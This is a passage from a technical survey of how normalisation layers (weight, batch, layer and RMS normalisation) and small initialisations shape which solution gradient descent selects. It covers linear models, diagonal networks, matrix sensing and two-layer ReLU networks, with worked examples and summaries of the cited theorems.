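The solution is u⊥ = u⊥(0) exp((g(0)² − g²)/(2c)). Multiplying by g shows that training multiplies w⊥ by

φ = (g_end/g_0) exp((g_0² − g_end²)/(2c)),

where g_0 and g_end are the lengths of w at the start and end. Wu, Dobriban and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization*, derived this relation for gradient flow with c > 0 and linearly independent inputs. They showed that training either fits the data or approaches g = 0, and that starting with a lower loss than the zero predictor rules out the second outcome. Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, extended the formula to other convex losses whose minimisers all make the same predictions on the training data.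 They also proved that w converges, under the same condition on the starting loss.

Normalisation brings the endpoint closer to the shortest fit when φ is below 1. The function g e^(−g²/(2c)) rises until g = √c and then falls, so φ is below 1 if w starts with a length of at least √c and ends longer. φ is above 1 if w ends shorter than it started but no shorter than √c.

For example, if the input is (1, 0) and the target is 2, the vectors that fit are (2, z) for any z, and the shortest is (2, 0). Solving the formula for z gives these endpoints.

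| Start | Plain flow | Normalised, c = 1 | Normalised, c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0.8) | (2, 0.34) | (2, 0.004) |
| (0.06, 0.08) | (2, 0.08) | (2, 0.21) | (2, 0.0005) |
| (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2.09) | (2, 2.36) |

From (0.6, 0.8), normalisation removes more than half of the unneeded second coefficient at c = 1 and almost all of it at c = 0.25. From (0.06, 0.08) with c = 1, it does worse than plain flow. Such a short vector turns slowly, so w first grows along its starting direction and the second coefficient grows with it. This start is an exception to Wu and colleagues' description of starts shorter than the final fit as favourable. From (3, 1) the prediction has to fall, and training lowers it partly by turning w away from the input.

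Apart from its speed, the path of w depends on c and ‖v‖ only through c‖v‖², so the last column also describes c = 1 with v starting at length 0.5. The starting length of v doesn't affect the initial predictor, but it changes the selected fit and appears in Vega and colleagues' formula. If v starts at length 10 with c = 1, the first start leads to about (2, 2.38), because the direction barely turns and most of the fitting comes from changes in g.

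For finite steps, Wu and colleagues analysed a variant that rescales v to length 1 after every step. When a gradient step lengthens v, the rescaling shrinks u⊥, the part outside the span of the inputs. Suppose the inputs are orthonormal and g_0 is less than the length of the shortest fit. If g stays fixed at first and the direction is trained with step size 1/g², each step multiplies u⊥ by at most g_0 divided by that length. If u starts at (0.6, 0.8), its second entry falls from 0.8 to 0.37, 0.18 and 0.09 in three steps. Training g afterwards ends close to the shortest fit. For other inputs, the first stage works if g_0 is below a limit that depends on the eigenvalues of the data.

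A small c is a disadvantage for training speed, however. Wu and colleagues guarantee that the loss shrinks at least at a rate proportional to the smaller of c and the lowest value of g² during training.

### Diagonal networks from larger starting weights

In a diagonal linear network, plain gradient flow generally needs small starting weights to reach a solution with close to the smallest l1 norm. *Robust Implicit Regularization via Weight Normalization* (Chou, Rauhut and Ward, 2023) showed that normalisation can relax this requirement. The paper uses coefficients b_j = w_j^D with depth D ≥ 2, so they cannot be negative, and normalises the whole vector w with a single length parameter g.

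At depth 2, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_j is w_j h_j, where the vector h is a combination of the inputs. With ‖v‖ = 1, the flow becomes

d(log u_j)/dt = −g² h_j − (1/(2c)) dg²/dt.

Integrating and adding log g gives

log w_j(end) = log(φ w_j(0)) + k_j,

where k is a combination of the inputs and φ is the same factor as in least squares. Plain gradient flow satisfies this equation with φ = 1. Normalised training from w(0) therefore ends where plain flow would end if it started from φ w(0). When φ is tiny, training has the sparsity bias of a tiny initialisation although the actual weights start at a moderate size. The same factor applies at greater depths.

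The theorem assumes that a non-negative fit exists, that all starting weights are positive, and that some vector with only positive entries is at right angles to every input. It also requires

√c ≤ g_0 ≤ B^(1/D),

where B is the Euclidean norm of the shortest fit. Chou and colleagues proved convergence at depth 2 but assumed it at greater depths. These conditions ensure that φ is at most 1. With D = 2, B = 2, g_0 = 1 and c = 0.1, for example, the weights effectively start at least 100 times smaller than they really do.

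In their main experiment, the true vector had 1,000 entries, with ten of them nonzero and adding up to 10. The researchers took 150 random measurements and trained with c = 0.1, starting from coefficients that added up to 0.1. Normalisation reduced the l1 error by a factor of about 174,000 at depth 2 and 92,000 at depth 3. Such a large gain is plausible given the formula, because at depth 2, g² is the sum of the coefficients, so it rises from 0.1 to about 10, and φ is about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

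Normalisation did no better than plain gradient descent when the coefficients initially summed to 1 and c was 10, a setting that violates the theorem's condition. Here φ is about 2 if training recovers the true vector, so normalisation acts like a larger initialisation. Normalisation still helped, but less, in a test with both positive and negative coefficients, which the theorem does not cover.

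The benefit also depends on how the length is trained. If g² replaces the constant c, both factors in the equation for dw/dt equal g² when ‖v‖ = 1. The vector w then follows the path of plain gradient flow at a different speed and reaches the same endpoint. Chou and colleagues proved that their error bound does not improve in this case.

### Exponential weight normalisation

Exponential weight normalisation writes the length as g = e^s and trains s. This gives dg/dt = g (ds/dt) = −g² (u·∇L), so the length changes g² times as fast as it would under gradient flow without normalisation. For a single weight vector with ‖v‖ = 1, training selects the same fit as it would without normalisation.

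In a network, however, every neuron has its own speed. If w_i is the weight vector of neuron i and ∇_i L is the gradient with respect to it,

dw_i/dt = −‖w_i‖² ∇_i L.

Under weight normalisation, neurons with longer weight vectors learn faster. Morwani and Ramaswamy (2020) argued in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent for Weight Normalized Smooth Homogeneous Neural Nets* that a few neurons therefore come to dominate the network.

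Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the output be 2w_1 + w_2, as for a linear model with input (2, 1), and train it on the label +1 with the exponential loss, normalising each weight separately. If k is the integral of the loss over time, then

1/w_1 = 1/w_1(0) − 2k and 1/w_2 = 1/w_2(0) − k.

These equations have the same form as those for a diagonal network of depth three. From (1, 1), w_1 goes to infinity as k approaches 1/2, while w_2 only reaches 2, so the direction tends to (1, 0). From (1, 3), w_2 goes to infinity first, so the direction tends to (0, 1). Plain gradient flow adds a growing multiple of (2, 1) to the weights, so their direction tends to that of (2, 1) from both starting points. When Morwani and Ramaswamy trained a two-weight linear network on this example from five starting points, the weights moved towards one axis or the other under exponential normalisation.

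Their general argument concerns late training, when each growing weight vector points against its own gradient. Let G_i be the length of neuron i's gradient. Under standard weight normalisation, ‖w_i‖ grows at a rate close to G_i, so the lengths settle in the same ratio as the gradients. Under exponential normalisation,

d/dt log(‖w_i‖/‖w_j‖) ≈ ‖w_i‖ G_i − ‖w_j‖ G_j.

The two neurons stay comparable in size only if the two products on the right-hand side balance, and this balance is unstable. If ‖w_i‖ is slightly too large, the right-hand side is positive and the ratio grows until w_j is negligible compared with w_i.

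The result covers exponential and cross-entropy losses and requires a smooth homogeneous network. It also assumes that the loss tends to zero, that the weights and the vector of per-example losses converge in direction, and that the limiting direction classifies every example correctly. Having few active neurons does not always change the predictor. For fully connected linear networks on separable data drawn from a continuous distribution, Morwani and Ramaswamy showed that both normalisations still lead to the l2 maximum-margin direction, under the same training assumptions.

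They also tested networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and so violate the smoothness assumption. On the XOR problem, where opposite corners of a square share a label, their architecture needed at least four hidden neurons. The network trained with exponential normalisation used exactly four of its 20, while the unnormalised network used them all. On MNIST, they removed the first-layer neurons whose weights had grown least. Exponential normalisation preserved accuracy better than the alternatives, but only after training to a very low loss.

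It changes how fast the loss falls by only a logarithmic factor. With a constant step size, the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)²) at any depth. For standard normalisation and for unnormalised networks, the rate is 1/(t (log t)^(2 − 2/D)), where D is the power in the definition of homogeneity.

### Faster matrix sensing

Wei, Zhang and colleagues extended weight normalisation from vectors to matrices in *On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing* (October 2025). To recover an m × m positive semidefinite matrix of rank q, they write it as XΘXᵀ. The m × r matrix X has orthonormal columns and acts as the direction, while the symmetric r × r matrix Θ acts as the length. They make the columns of X orthonormal again at the end of each step on X. The excess width is r − q.

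They proved that, from a random X, training recovers the true matrix with high probability. A first phase lasts at most on the order of κ⁴m⁴r⁴q²/(r − q)⁸ steps, where κ is the ratio of the true matrix's largest to smallest nonzero singular value. After that, a bound on the error shrinks at every step by the factor

1 − C (r − q)⁴/(κ⁴ m² r² q),

where C is a constant. Without normalisation, according to an earlier lower bound that they cite, the error of gradient descent with excess width falls no faster than 1/t from a small random start, even with unlimited data.

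Excess width improves the guarantee because a random subspace with more dimensions overlaps more with X's target subspace. For q = 5, increasing r from 6 to 10 makes the guaranteed reduction per step 225 times larger. At r = m, X already spans the whole space and only Θ needs training.

This theorem requires measurements that preserve the size of every matrix of rank at most r + q + 1 almost exactly, with a relative error of order (r − q)⁶/(κ²m³r⁴q). Only one symmetric matrix fits measurements this accurate, so the theorem is about speed rather than which solution is selected.

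The main experiments also had enough measurements to determine the matrix. With m = 300, q = 5 and 50,000 measurements, normalised training converged faster as r rose from 50 to 100, while plain gradient descent became slightly slower. In another test with m = 10 and κ between 50 and 100, normalised training passed through a plateau and then converged geometrically, whereas gradient descent slowed down.

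In an image test by Wei and colleagues, many different matrices did fit the measurements. They turned a 32 × 32 picture of a horse into a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of rank 1 and took 50,000 measurements, fewer than a tenth of the matrix's free entries. With r = 100, 100 steps of normalised training took about as long as 200 steps of gradient descent and gave a more accurate picture. Faster convergence alone could explain the difference, since the test did not compare the fits the two methods would eventually reach.

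## Which classifier does batch normalisation select?

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 for the layers of deep networks. It rescales a model's outputs by their spread over the training examples, whereas weight normalisation uses only the weights. In a linear classifier with logistic loss, plain gradient descent selects the direction with the largest Euclidean margin. With batch normalisation, it instead selects a direction that gives all the training examples the same margin.

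Cao, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models*, analysed the classifier

f(x) = γ (w·x − w·x̄) / s(w),

where x̄ is the mean of the training inputs, s(w) is the standard deviation of w·x_1, …, w·x_n, and γ is a trainable number. If the inputs have mean zero, this becomes f(x) = γ (w·x)/s(w), and s(w) is the root mean square of the w·x_i. New inputs use the same s(w), computed from the training data. Doubling w also doubles s(w), so the output is scale invariant in w.

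### Why equal margins give the lowest loss

In this section each example has its own margin, m_i = y_i (w·x_i)/s(w). For any w, the definition of s(w) gives

m_1² + … + m_n² = n.

The smallest margin therefore cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when every margin equals 1. Making one output larger than necessary increases s(w), which shrinks the margins of all the other examples.

The same constraint determines the lowest loss. Let ℓ be the logistic loss of one example. Since ℓ is convex and decreasing, and the average margin is at most 1,

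average of ℓ(γ m_i) ≥ ℓ(γ × average margin) ≥ ℓ(γ).

Equal margins achieve the lower bound, so they are optimal for every positive γ, and not only in the limit of long training.

For example, suppose (1, 0) and (2, 1) have label +1 and their negatives, (−1, 0) and (−2, −1), have label −1, so the mean is zero.

| Direction of w | y (w·x) | Normalised margins | Euclidean margin | Average loss at γ = 3 |
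|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 2 | 0.63 and 1.26 | 1 | 0.081 |
| (1, −1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.71 | 0.049 |

Plain logistic regression selects (1, 0), and the normalised model selects (1, −1). The first classifier labels the new input (1, 2) as +1, and the second labels it as −1.

### The theorem and its rate

Cao and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches equal margins if some w satisfies y_i (w·x_i) = 1 for every example. If the inputs have mean zero, the values w·x_i add up to zero, so this condition requires equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A model that only rescales, without subtracting the mean, does not need balanced classes. The theorem covers full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss. γ must start at 1, and the part of w in the span of the inputs must start with a size below a threshold set by the data. The step size must also be below such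 a threshold.

Under these conditions the loss falls like 1/t. The average squared difference between the margins of two examples, D, is eventually at most a constant times

exp(−c log² t),

where c depends on the data and the starting weights. This is faster than any power of 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million halves 1/log t, the rate for plain logistic regression, but it quadruples log² t, so a factor of 0.01 becomes 10⁻⁸.

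The rate is faster because w can turn without growing. Once the margins are nearly equal, each example's loss has a slope of about e^(−γ), so γ grows like log t. The proof shows that the pull towards equal margins is at least of order γ e^(−γ). Each unit increase in γ therefore lowers log D by at least an amount proportional to γ, so the total fall is at least of order γ², or log² t. The constant c is inversely proportional to the squared starting length of w in the span of the inputs, because a shorter w turns faster.

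Part of this advantage comes from comparing with unnormalised classifiers trained at a constant step size. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* lists results in which unnormalised classifiers approach the maximum margin at a polynomial rate when gradient descent divides each step by the length of the gradient, and at a geometric rate with a more aggressive schedule.

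Equal training margins don't fully determine an overparameterised classifier. As in a plain linear model, the part of w perpendicular to the inputs never changes, while the rest of w keeps almost its starting length. If w starts in the span of the inputs, it ends in the direction of the shortest w with y_i (w·x_i) = 1. Squared-loss training from zero, with the labels as targets, selects the same direction. If w starts outside the span, the perpendicular part remains a substantial share of w and can affect predictions on new inputs. In plain logistic regression, the perpendicular part's share tends to zero because w grows without bound.

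The theorem also requires s(w) to come from the full training set, but in practice each step usually computes it from a small batch. *On the Training Instability of Shuffling SGD with Batch Normalization* (Wu, Yun and Sra, 2023) proves that, for regression with a normalised linear network trained on small batches, the solution depends on how the examples are shuffled and can differ from that of full-batch gradient descent. The paper also constructs classification problems in which training diverges if every pass uses the same random order, but not if each pass uses a new one.

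### Equal margins for every patch

Cao and colleagues extended the theorem to a two-layer linear convolutional network. Each input consists of P patches, which are vectors x^(1), …, x^(P), and the network applies one filter w to all of them:

g(x) = γ (w·x^(1) + … + w·x^(P)) / s(w).

Here s(w) is the root mean square of w·x^(p) over all patches of all training inputs. If some w gives y (w·x^(p)) = 1 for every training patch, gradient descent makes the margins of all patches equal, under similar conditions and at the same rate in t.

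Without normalisation, the network's output depends only on the sum of the patches. Suppose the positive example has patches (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the negative example has the same patches with their signs flipped. Training without normalisation then selects the direction of the positive example's sum, (2, 1), which gives the patches margins in the ratio 4 to 1. Normalised training selects (1, 2), which gives them equal margins. Squared-loss regression without normalisation would also select (2, 1), so in this model the equal-margin solution differs from the least-squares solution.

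### Evidence from experiments

In a simulation by Cao and colleagues, a normalised linear model reached equal margins on 50 random Gaussian inputs with 1,000 entries each, and an unnormalised model did not. This shows that the models differ in speed, but they probably approach the same final classifier. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) studies when every training example becomes a support vector, so that the maximum-margin classifier also has equal margins. This requires the dimension to grow faster than the number of examples. In the simulation, an example fails to be a support vector only if a random sum with a standard deviation of about √(50/1,000) = 0.22 exceeds roughly 1. This is very unlikely, so both models almost certainly have the same limiting margins.

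*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that equal margins can also arise in nonlinear networks without normalisation when the inputs are nearly orthogonal.

Cao and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a deep convolutional network, to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, they measured how much its output varied across the images that activated it. The outputs were more uniform with batch normalisation. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the network was nonlinear and trained with stochastic gradient descent.

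### When equal margins help prediction

Equal margins help when every training example, or every patch, contains the same reliable signal. In one problem that Cao and colleagues constructed, each patch is the label times a fixed vector u, plus strong noise at right angles to u. Each of the n training inputs has at least four patches, and each patch has 2n dimensions. With at least 4n patches in total, the margins can be equal only if w points along u, so the classifier makes no errors on new inputs. The maximum-margin classifier has to fit only the n sums of patches, so it can separate them using the noise, and its error rate on new inputs stays above a positive constant as n grows.

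The second problem has a strong feature that reveals the label for most inputs. In a fraction n^(−3/4) of inputs, the strong feature has a random sign and only a much weaker feature reveals the label. The equal-margin classifier must use the weak feature to give these examples the same margin as the others. It errs with probability at most n^(−10), while the maximum-margin classifier errs with probability at least n^(−3/4)/4.

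*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without using normalisation. In its linear model, one feature always determines the label, and a shortcut feature usually agrees with it. Maximising the margin makes the classifier rely more on the shortcut, while equal margins guarantee that it uses only the reliable feature. Loss functions that encourage equal margins also reduced reliance on shortcuts in image and language tasks.

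Equal margins can harm prediction when examples naturally lie at different distances from the boundary. In the four-point example, suppose the true label depends only on the sign of the first entry. The maximum-margin direction (1, 0) is then exactly right, but the equal-margin direction (1, −1) mislabels the point (1, 2), because it puts weight on the irrelevant second entry to bring the easy example closer to the boundary. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that other examples can just as well favour the maximum margin.

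### Weight decay and flatter solutions

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks the weights slightly at every step:

w(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) w(t) − η ∇L(w(t)),

where λ sets its strength. If the loss is scale invariant in all the weights, shrinking them does not change the predictor, but it does increase the effective step size for their direction. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, showed that this can change which solution training selects.

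They measured flatness by the spherical sharpness, the sharpness after scaling w to length 1. Near a fit the gradient is small, so weight decay shortens w, which raises the effective step size until it reaches about 2 divided by the spherical sharpness. Gradient descent then overshoots in the direction of greatest curvature, and w jumps back and forth across the set of fits. The gradients become larger and lengthen w, which lowers the effective step size again. As this cycle repeats, the oscillation gradually moves w towards fits with lower spherical sharpness.

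The theorem requires a smooth loss that is scale invariant in all the weights, and a smooth set of local minima where the loss curves upwards in every direction out of the set. It also requires a unique largest eigenvalue and a sufficiently small ηλ. Training must start near a minimum, with a small random displacement and an effective step size close to the threshold. With high probability, the direction of w then follows a gradient flow that lowers the logarithm of the spherical sharpness, and each training step advances this flow by a time of ηλ.

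Lyu and colleagues applied this to overparameterised linear regression with batch normalisation, holding the mean and variance of the output fixed at those of the targets. The flow ends at the shortest coefficient vector b that fits the data with an intercept, where b holds the coefficients that the normalised model applies to the inputs. The spherical sharpness of a fit equals ‖b‖² times a constant that is the same for all fits, so the flattest fit has the shortest b.

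For example, take the inputs (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) with targets 1, −1, 1 and −1. The fits are (1, 1, z) for any z, and with the mean squared error their spherical sharpness is 2 + z². The third weight receives no gradient, so each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. Weight decay also shrinks the first two weights, but the oscillations keep restoring their length, so z shrinks like e^(−ηλt). With ηλ = 10⁻⁴, a tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 steps. The bias depends on finite steps, however small. Under gradient flow there are no oscillations, so once the model fits, all three weights shrink in proportion and z stays the same.

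In a simulation of normalised regression, the training loss fell to about 10⁻¹⁴ in the first 1,000 steps, at which point the test loss was 0.26. When the oscillations began, the training loss rose to around 10⁻⁴, but the test loss fell to 0.16. Lyu and colleagues also completed a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 800 entries. They modelled it as a product of two full matrices and applied batch normalisation to the product's entries. As the spherical sharpness dropped, the test loss fell from 1.12 to 0.013 and the solution moved towards low rank. They left open the question of why flatness favours low rank in this setting.

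They observed a similar pattern when training VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent. The network fitted all the training images after about 680 steps. Over the next roughly 47,000 steps, the spherical sharpness fell and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, after which accuracy reached 84.3%. Most of the gain came after the steady decline in sharpness that the theorem describes. Without weight decay, accuracy stayed at 66.4%, and without normalisation it was 56.8%.

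Than (2025) notes in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* that practical normalisation layers add a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. This makes scale invariance only approximate, whereas the theory of Lyu and colleagues assumes it is exact.

### Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation

Layer normalisation takes each input separately, subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. RMS normalisation divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Both are common in language models.

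*The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem that covers normalised networks trained by gradient flow on the exponential loss, or on cross-entropy with several classes. The theorem assumes that the loss has become low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly, and that the suitably rescaled weights converge. If the last hidden layer is normalised, training leads to a KKT point of a margin problem that penalises only the output layer's weights and bias.

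In the linear model with batch normalisation, only γ is penalised, and γ can be smallest when all the margins are equal. Every KKT point of this model has equal margins, because if the margins differ, we can increase the smallest margin by adding to w a small multiple of a vector v that satisfies y_i (v·x_i) = 1 for every i.

For layer normalisation, Kunin and colleagues described the global optimum of the margin problem. They assumed that the earlier layers can map the training inputs to any normalised activations and that the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes. At any global optimum, that layer maps all training inputs of a class to a single point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. The output weights for each class are aligned with its point, and the network assigns a new input to the class with the nearest point. Researchers had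 already observed this pattern, known as neural collapse, in trained networks. However, the theorem guarantees only a KKT point, so training could end at one without neural collapse.

Kunin and colleagues expected similar results for other kinds of normalisation, but their proof of neural collapse uses layer normalisation's zero mean and fixed length. There is no matching proof for RMS normalisation, although the general theorem applies if its assumptions about training hold.

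Other results concern which functions a network can represent, not which one training selects. Than proved that batch, layer and group normalisation can reduce a bound on how strongly a network's output responds to its input. When the activations entering the normalisation layers vary widely, the reduction is exponential in the number of these layers.

Subtracting the mean also makes some weights redundant. After layer normalisation without trainable scales and shifts, the activations add up to zero, so adding the same number to every weight of a neuron in the next layer doesn't change its output. RMS normalisation doesn't create this redundancy. Consistent with this, *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) found that RMS normalisation left a measure of the next layer's effective number of parameters essentially unchanged.

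Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*. Networks with batch or layer normalisation after each ReLU spread their predictions evenly over the classes, while those with normalisation before the ReLU often favoured one class. The results for layer normalisation also hold for RMS normalisation, because the mean that layer normalisation subtracts vanishes at initialisation. In experiments with unnormalised networks, an initial preference for one class led to unequal accuracy across classes early in training.

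## Which function does a two-layer ReLU network select under squared loss?

A two-layer ReLU network is a weighted sum of m ReLU units:

f(x) = a_1 max(0, w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x + b_m).

Each term is a neuron with input weights w_j, a bias b_j and an output weight a_j. If the input is a single number, the neuron's output is flat on one side of the point −b_j/w_j and sloped on the other, so the slope of f changes by a_j|w_j| there. f is therefore piecewise linear, and the training data do not determine where it bends. A wide network in the lazy regime bends a little almost everywhere, whereas training from small weights tends to produce a network whose output comes from a few groups of neurons.

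Different weights can give the same function. For example, doubling w_j and b_j and halving a_j leaves f unchanged. Some of the theorems below describe the selected function, and others describe only the weights.

### Wide lazy networks select smooth curves

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) studies very wide networks trained by full-batch gradient descent with a small step size. The input weights and biases start at random values whose size does not depend on the width m, and the output weights start at about 1/√m. The derivative of the network's output f with respect to an input weight is proportional to that neuron's output weight, so it is of order 1/√m, while the derivative with respect to an output weight is of order 1. The kinks therefore hardly move, and training mostly adjusts the output weights. Since f is linear in those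 weights, gradient descent ends at the fit whose output weights are nearest to their starting values.

Suppose that k neurons have kinks close to the same point, all with |w_j| = 1. The slope there changes by s if each output weight moves by s/k, and the squared movements add up to s²/k. This sum is smaller where there are more kinks. It is also smaller if the function bends by s/2 in two such places, which gives s²/(2k), than if it bends by s in one. Training keeps the sum small, so it spreads the curvature out.

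For infinite width, this argument leads to the fit g that minimises

∫ (g''(x) − f_0''(x))² / ζ(x) dx,

where f_0 is the function that the network computes before training. The weight ζ(x) is the density of kinks at x times the average squared input weight of the neurons that have their kinks there. With high probability, a network of width m ends within order 1/√m of this function over the range of the training inputs. The theorem first subtracts a suitable straight line from the targets, since the penalty ignores straight lines, and it describes training on the original targets only approximately. It is a result about the function.

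The starting distribution determines ζ. If the input weights and biases are uniform on intervals around zero, and the bias interval is wide enough, ζ is constant over the data. The change g − f_0 is then a natural cubic spline, the interpolating curve with the smallest integral of the squared second derivative. If the input weights and biases are instead standard Gaussians, ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so curvature at x = 2 is penalised 25 times as heavily as the same curvature at x = 0. Jin and Montúfar also showed that a suitable starting distribution can produce any curvature penalty.

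Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the targets are 0, 1 and 0, ζ is constant, and the neurons start in pairs whose outputs cancel, so that f_0 = 0. Between 0 and 1 the spline is 1 − 1.5x² + 0.5x³, which is about 0.69 at x = 0.5. Joining the points by straight lines gives 0.5 there. An explicit penalty on the squared weights of an infinitely wide network would select the straight lines, because that penalty corresponds to the integral of |g''|, the total change of slope. This total is 2 for the straight lines and 3 for the spline.

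Stopping early gives a smoother curve that does not yet fit the data. After t steps, the network approximately minimises the squared error plus the curvature penalty times c/t, where c is a constant. For inputs with several entries, if the input weights are initially drawn uniformly from the unit sphere and the biases uniformly from a wide enough interval, the trained function minus f_0 is a linear function plus a sum of terms λ_j‖x − x_j‖³, one for each training input x_j.

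### Small weights turn before they grow

When the weights start small, the input weights change as well. From here on, a constant entry in the input replaces the bias, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors divided by 2n. Define for each neuron

D = (1/n) × the sum of (y_k − f(x_k)) x_k over the examples with w·x_k > 0.

The neuron is active on these examples and outputs zero on the others. Gradient flow gives

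dw/dt = aD and da/dt = w·D.

Both a² and ‖w‖² change at the rate 2a(w·D), so their difference keeps its starting value. This is the ReLU version of the conserved difference between the layers of a linear network. Suppose the neuron starts balanced, with |a| = ‖w‖. It then stays balanced, and the sign s of its output weight never changes. Writing w as its length times a direction u, we get

du/dt = s (D − (u·D) u) and d(log‖w‖)/dt = s (u·D).

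The first equation, which describes how a neuron turns, doesn't contain the length of w, so a tiny neuron turns as fast as a large one. But a neuron of size α takes time of order log(1/α) to grow to size 1.

For example, suppose D is fixed with length 1 and a neuron with s = 1 starts at right angles to it. The angle θ between them obeys dθ/dt = −sin θ. By t = 3, θ has fallen from 90 to 5.7 degrees and the neuron has grown about tenfold, so a neuron that started at size 10⁻⁶ is still only about 10⁻⁵.

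While all the neurons are this small, f is close to zero, and D is close to the sum of y_k x_k over the neuron's active examples, divided by n. D therefore depends on the neuron only through which examples are active. A neuron with a positive output weight turns towards its D until the two line up, and D changes whenever an example becomes active or inactive. Each possible set of active examples has at most one such resting direction, and there are usually far fewer resting directions than sets.

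Maennel and colleagues described this early alignment in 2018 with heuristic arguments. In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved a quantitative version for gradient flow. If α is below a threshold, after a time proportional to log(1/α) all the weights are still small, and nearly every neuron either points in one of the resting directions or is inactive on all examples. When the starting weights are of order α/√m, the threshold depends on the data but not on the width. The theorem covers both the squared and the logistic loss. It requires data from a continuous distribution, output weights that start at least as large as the neuron's input weights, and a function u·D(u) with no saddle on the sphere of directions. The last condition always holds for inputs with two entries. The theorem excludes neurons that start out pointing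 almost directly away from their resting direction, because they may take arbitrarily long to turn.

### Alignment can leave the network at a poor fit

A network whose neurons share a few directions computes a simple function, but it may be too simple for the data. Take the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. With the constant entry, the input vectors are (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1). Two neurons are enough to fit them:

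max(0, 1.056x + 0.05) + max(0, −1.056x + 0.05).

Training from small weights does not find this solution. Every pair of input vectors has a positive inner product and every target is positive, so a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on any example turns until it is active on all three. It settles in the direction of the average of y_k x_k, which here is (0, 0.7). The positive neurons then grow together. Since they are active on all examples, they act as a linear model and reach the least-squares line, which is the constant 0.7. The remaining errors y_k − f(x_k) are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3.

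At this point D is zero for every neuron that is active on all three examples. A positive neuron active only on the right-hand example could still grow and reduce the loss, but no such neuron remains. A neuron with a negative output weight could reduce the loss only if it output more at the middle input than the average of its outputs at the two ends, which is impossible because max(0, z) is convex. Training therefore stops with a positive loss.

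Boursier and Flammarion proved this for a range of similar three-point datasets. For small enough α, gradient flow ends at the least-squares predictions at any width, including the infinite-width limit. Earlier theorems guaranteed that infinitely wide networks reach zero loss, but only with a smooth activation function or infinitely many examples. In a simulation on a similar dataset, the network still computed the least-squares line after two million steps.

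In this example, starting with output weights smaller than the input weights lets the network fit the data. Some output weights change sign during alignment, and positive neurons survive in all directions. But in another experiment with such an unbalanced start, the network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons on data that needed eight. Boursier and Flammarion suggest an intermediate initialisation scale as a practical compromise, since a network with a large initialisation fits the data but learns in the lazy regime.

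### Orthogonal inputs and the minimum parameter norm

If the training inputs are orthogonal, moving a neuron's weights along one input does not change its response to the others. For such inputs, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved that gradient flow converges to zero loss when the initialisation scale α is small enough. As α tends to zero, the learned weights converge to an interpolating solution with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

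The theorem assumes orthonormal inputs, although their equal length is only for convenience. The targets must be nonzero, and the positive and negative targets must have different sums of squares. Each neuron starts balanced, with Gaussian input weights of size α and an output weight of random sign. For each sign, at least one neuron with an output weight of that sign must start active on all the examples with targets of that sign.

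To see how training selects this solution, let the inputs be the three coordinate directions and the targets 3, 4 and 1. A positive neuron that is active on all three turns towards (3, 4, 1). A neuron active on fewer examples has a shorter D and grows more slowly, so the first one fits all the data before the others matter. The selected function is

max(0, 3x_1 + 4x_2 + x_3).

For a balanced neuron, half the sum of its squared weights equals |a|‖w‖. Here the total is the length of (3, 4, 1), √26 ≈ 5.10, and no other fit has a smaller total. When the targets have both signs, a second neuron fits the negative targets in the same way.

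This result about weights also implies that the selected function has the smallest variation norm of all functions that fit the data. A function's variation norm is the smallest total of |a_j|‖w_j‖ over all networks that compute it, including infinitely wide ones. Boursier and colleagues note that the statement about weights is strictly stronger, since a function of minimal variation norm can also be computed by networks with larger weights.

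### Mildly overparameterised networks

The theorem's condition on the starting neurons requires a width that grows exponentially with n₊, the number of examples with positive targets. A random neuron has the right sign and is active on all n₊ of these examples with probability 2^(−n₊−1), which is about one in two million when n₊ = 20. Fitting the data takes far fewer neurons. A random neuron has the right sign for a given example and is active on it with probability ¼, so with 1,000 examples and 40 neurons, the chance that some example has no suitable neuron is at most about 1%.

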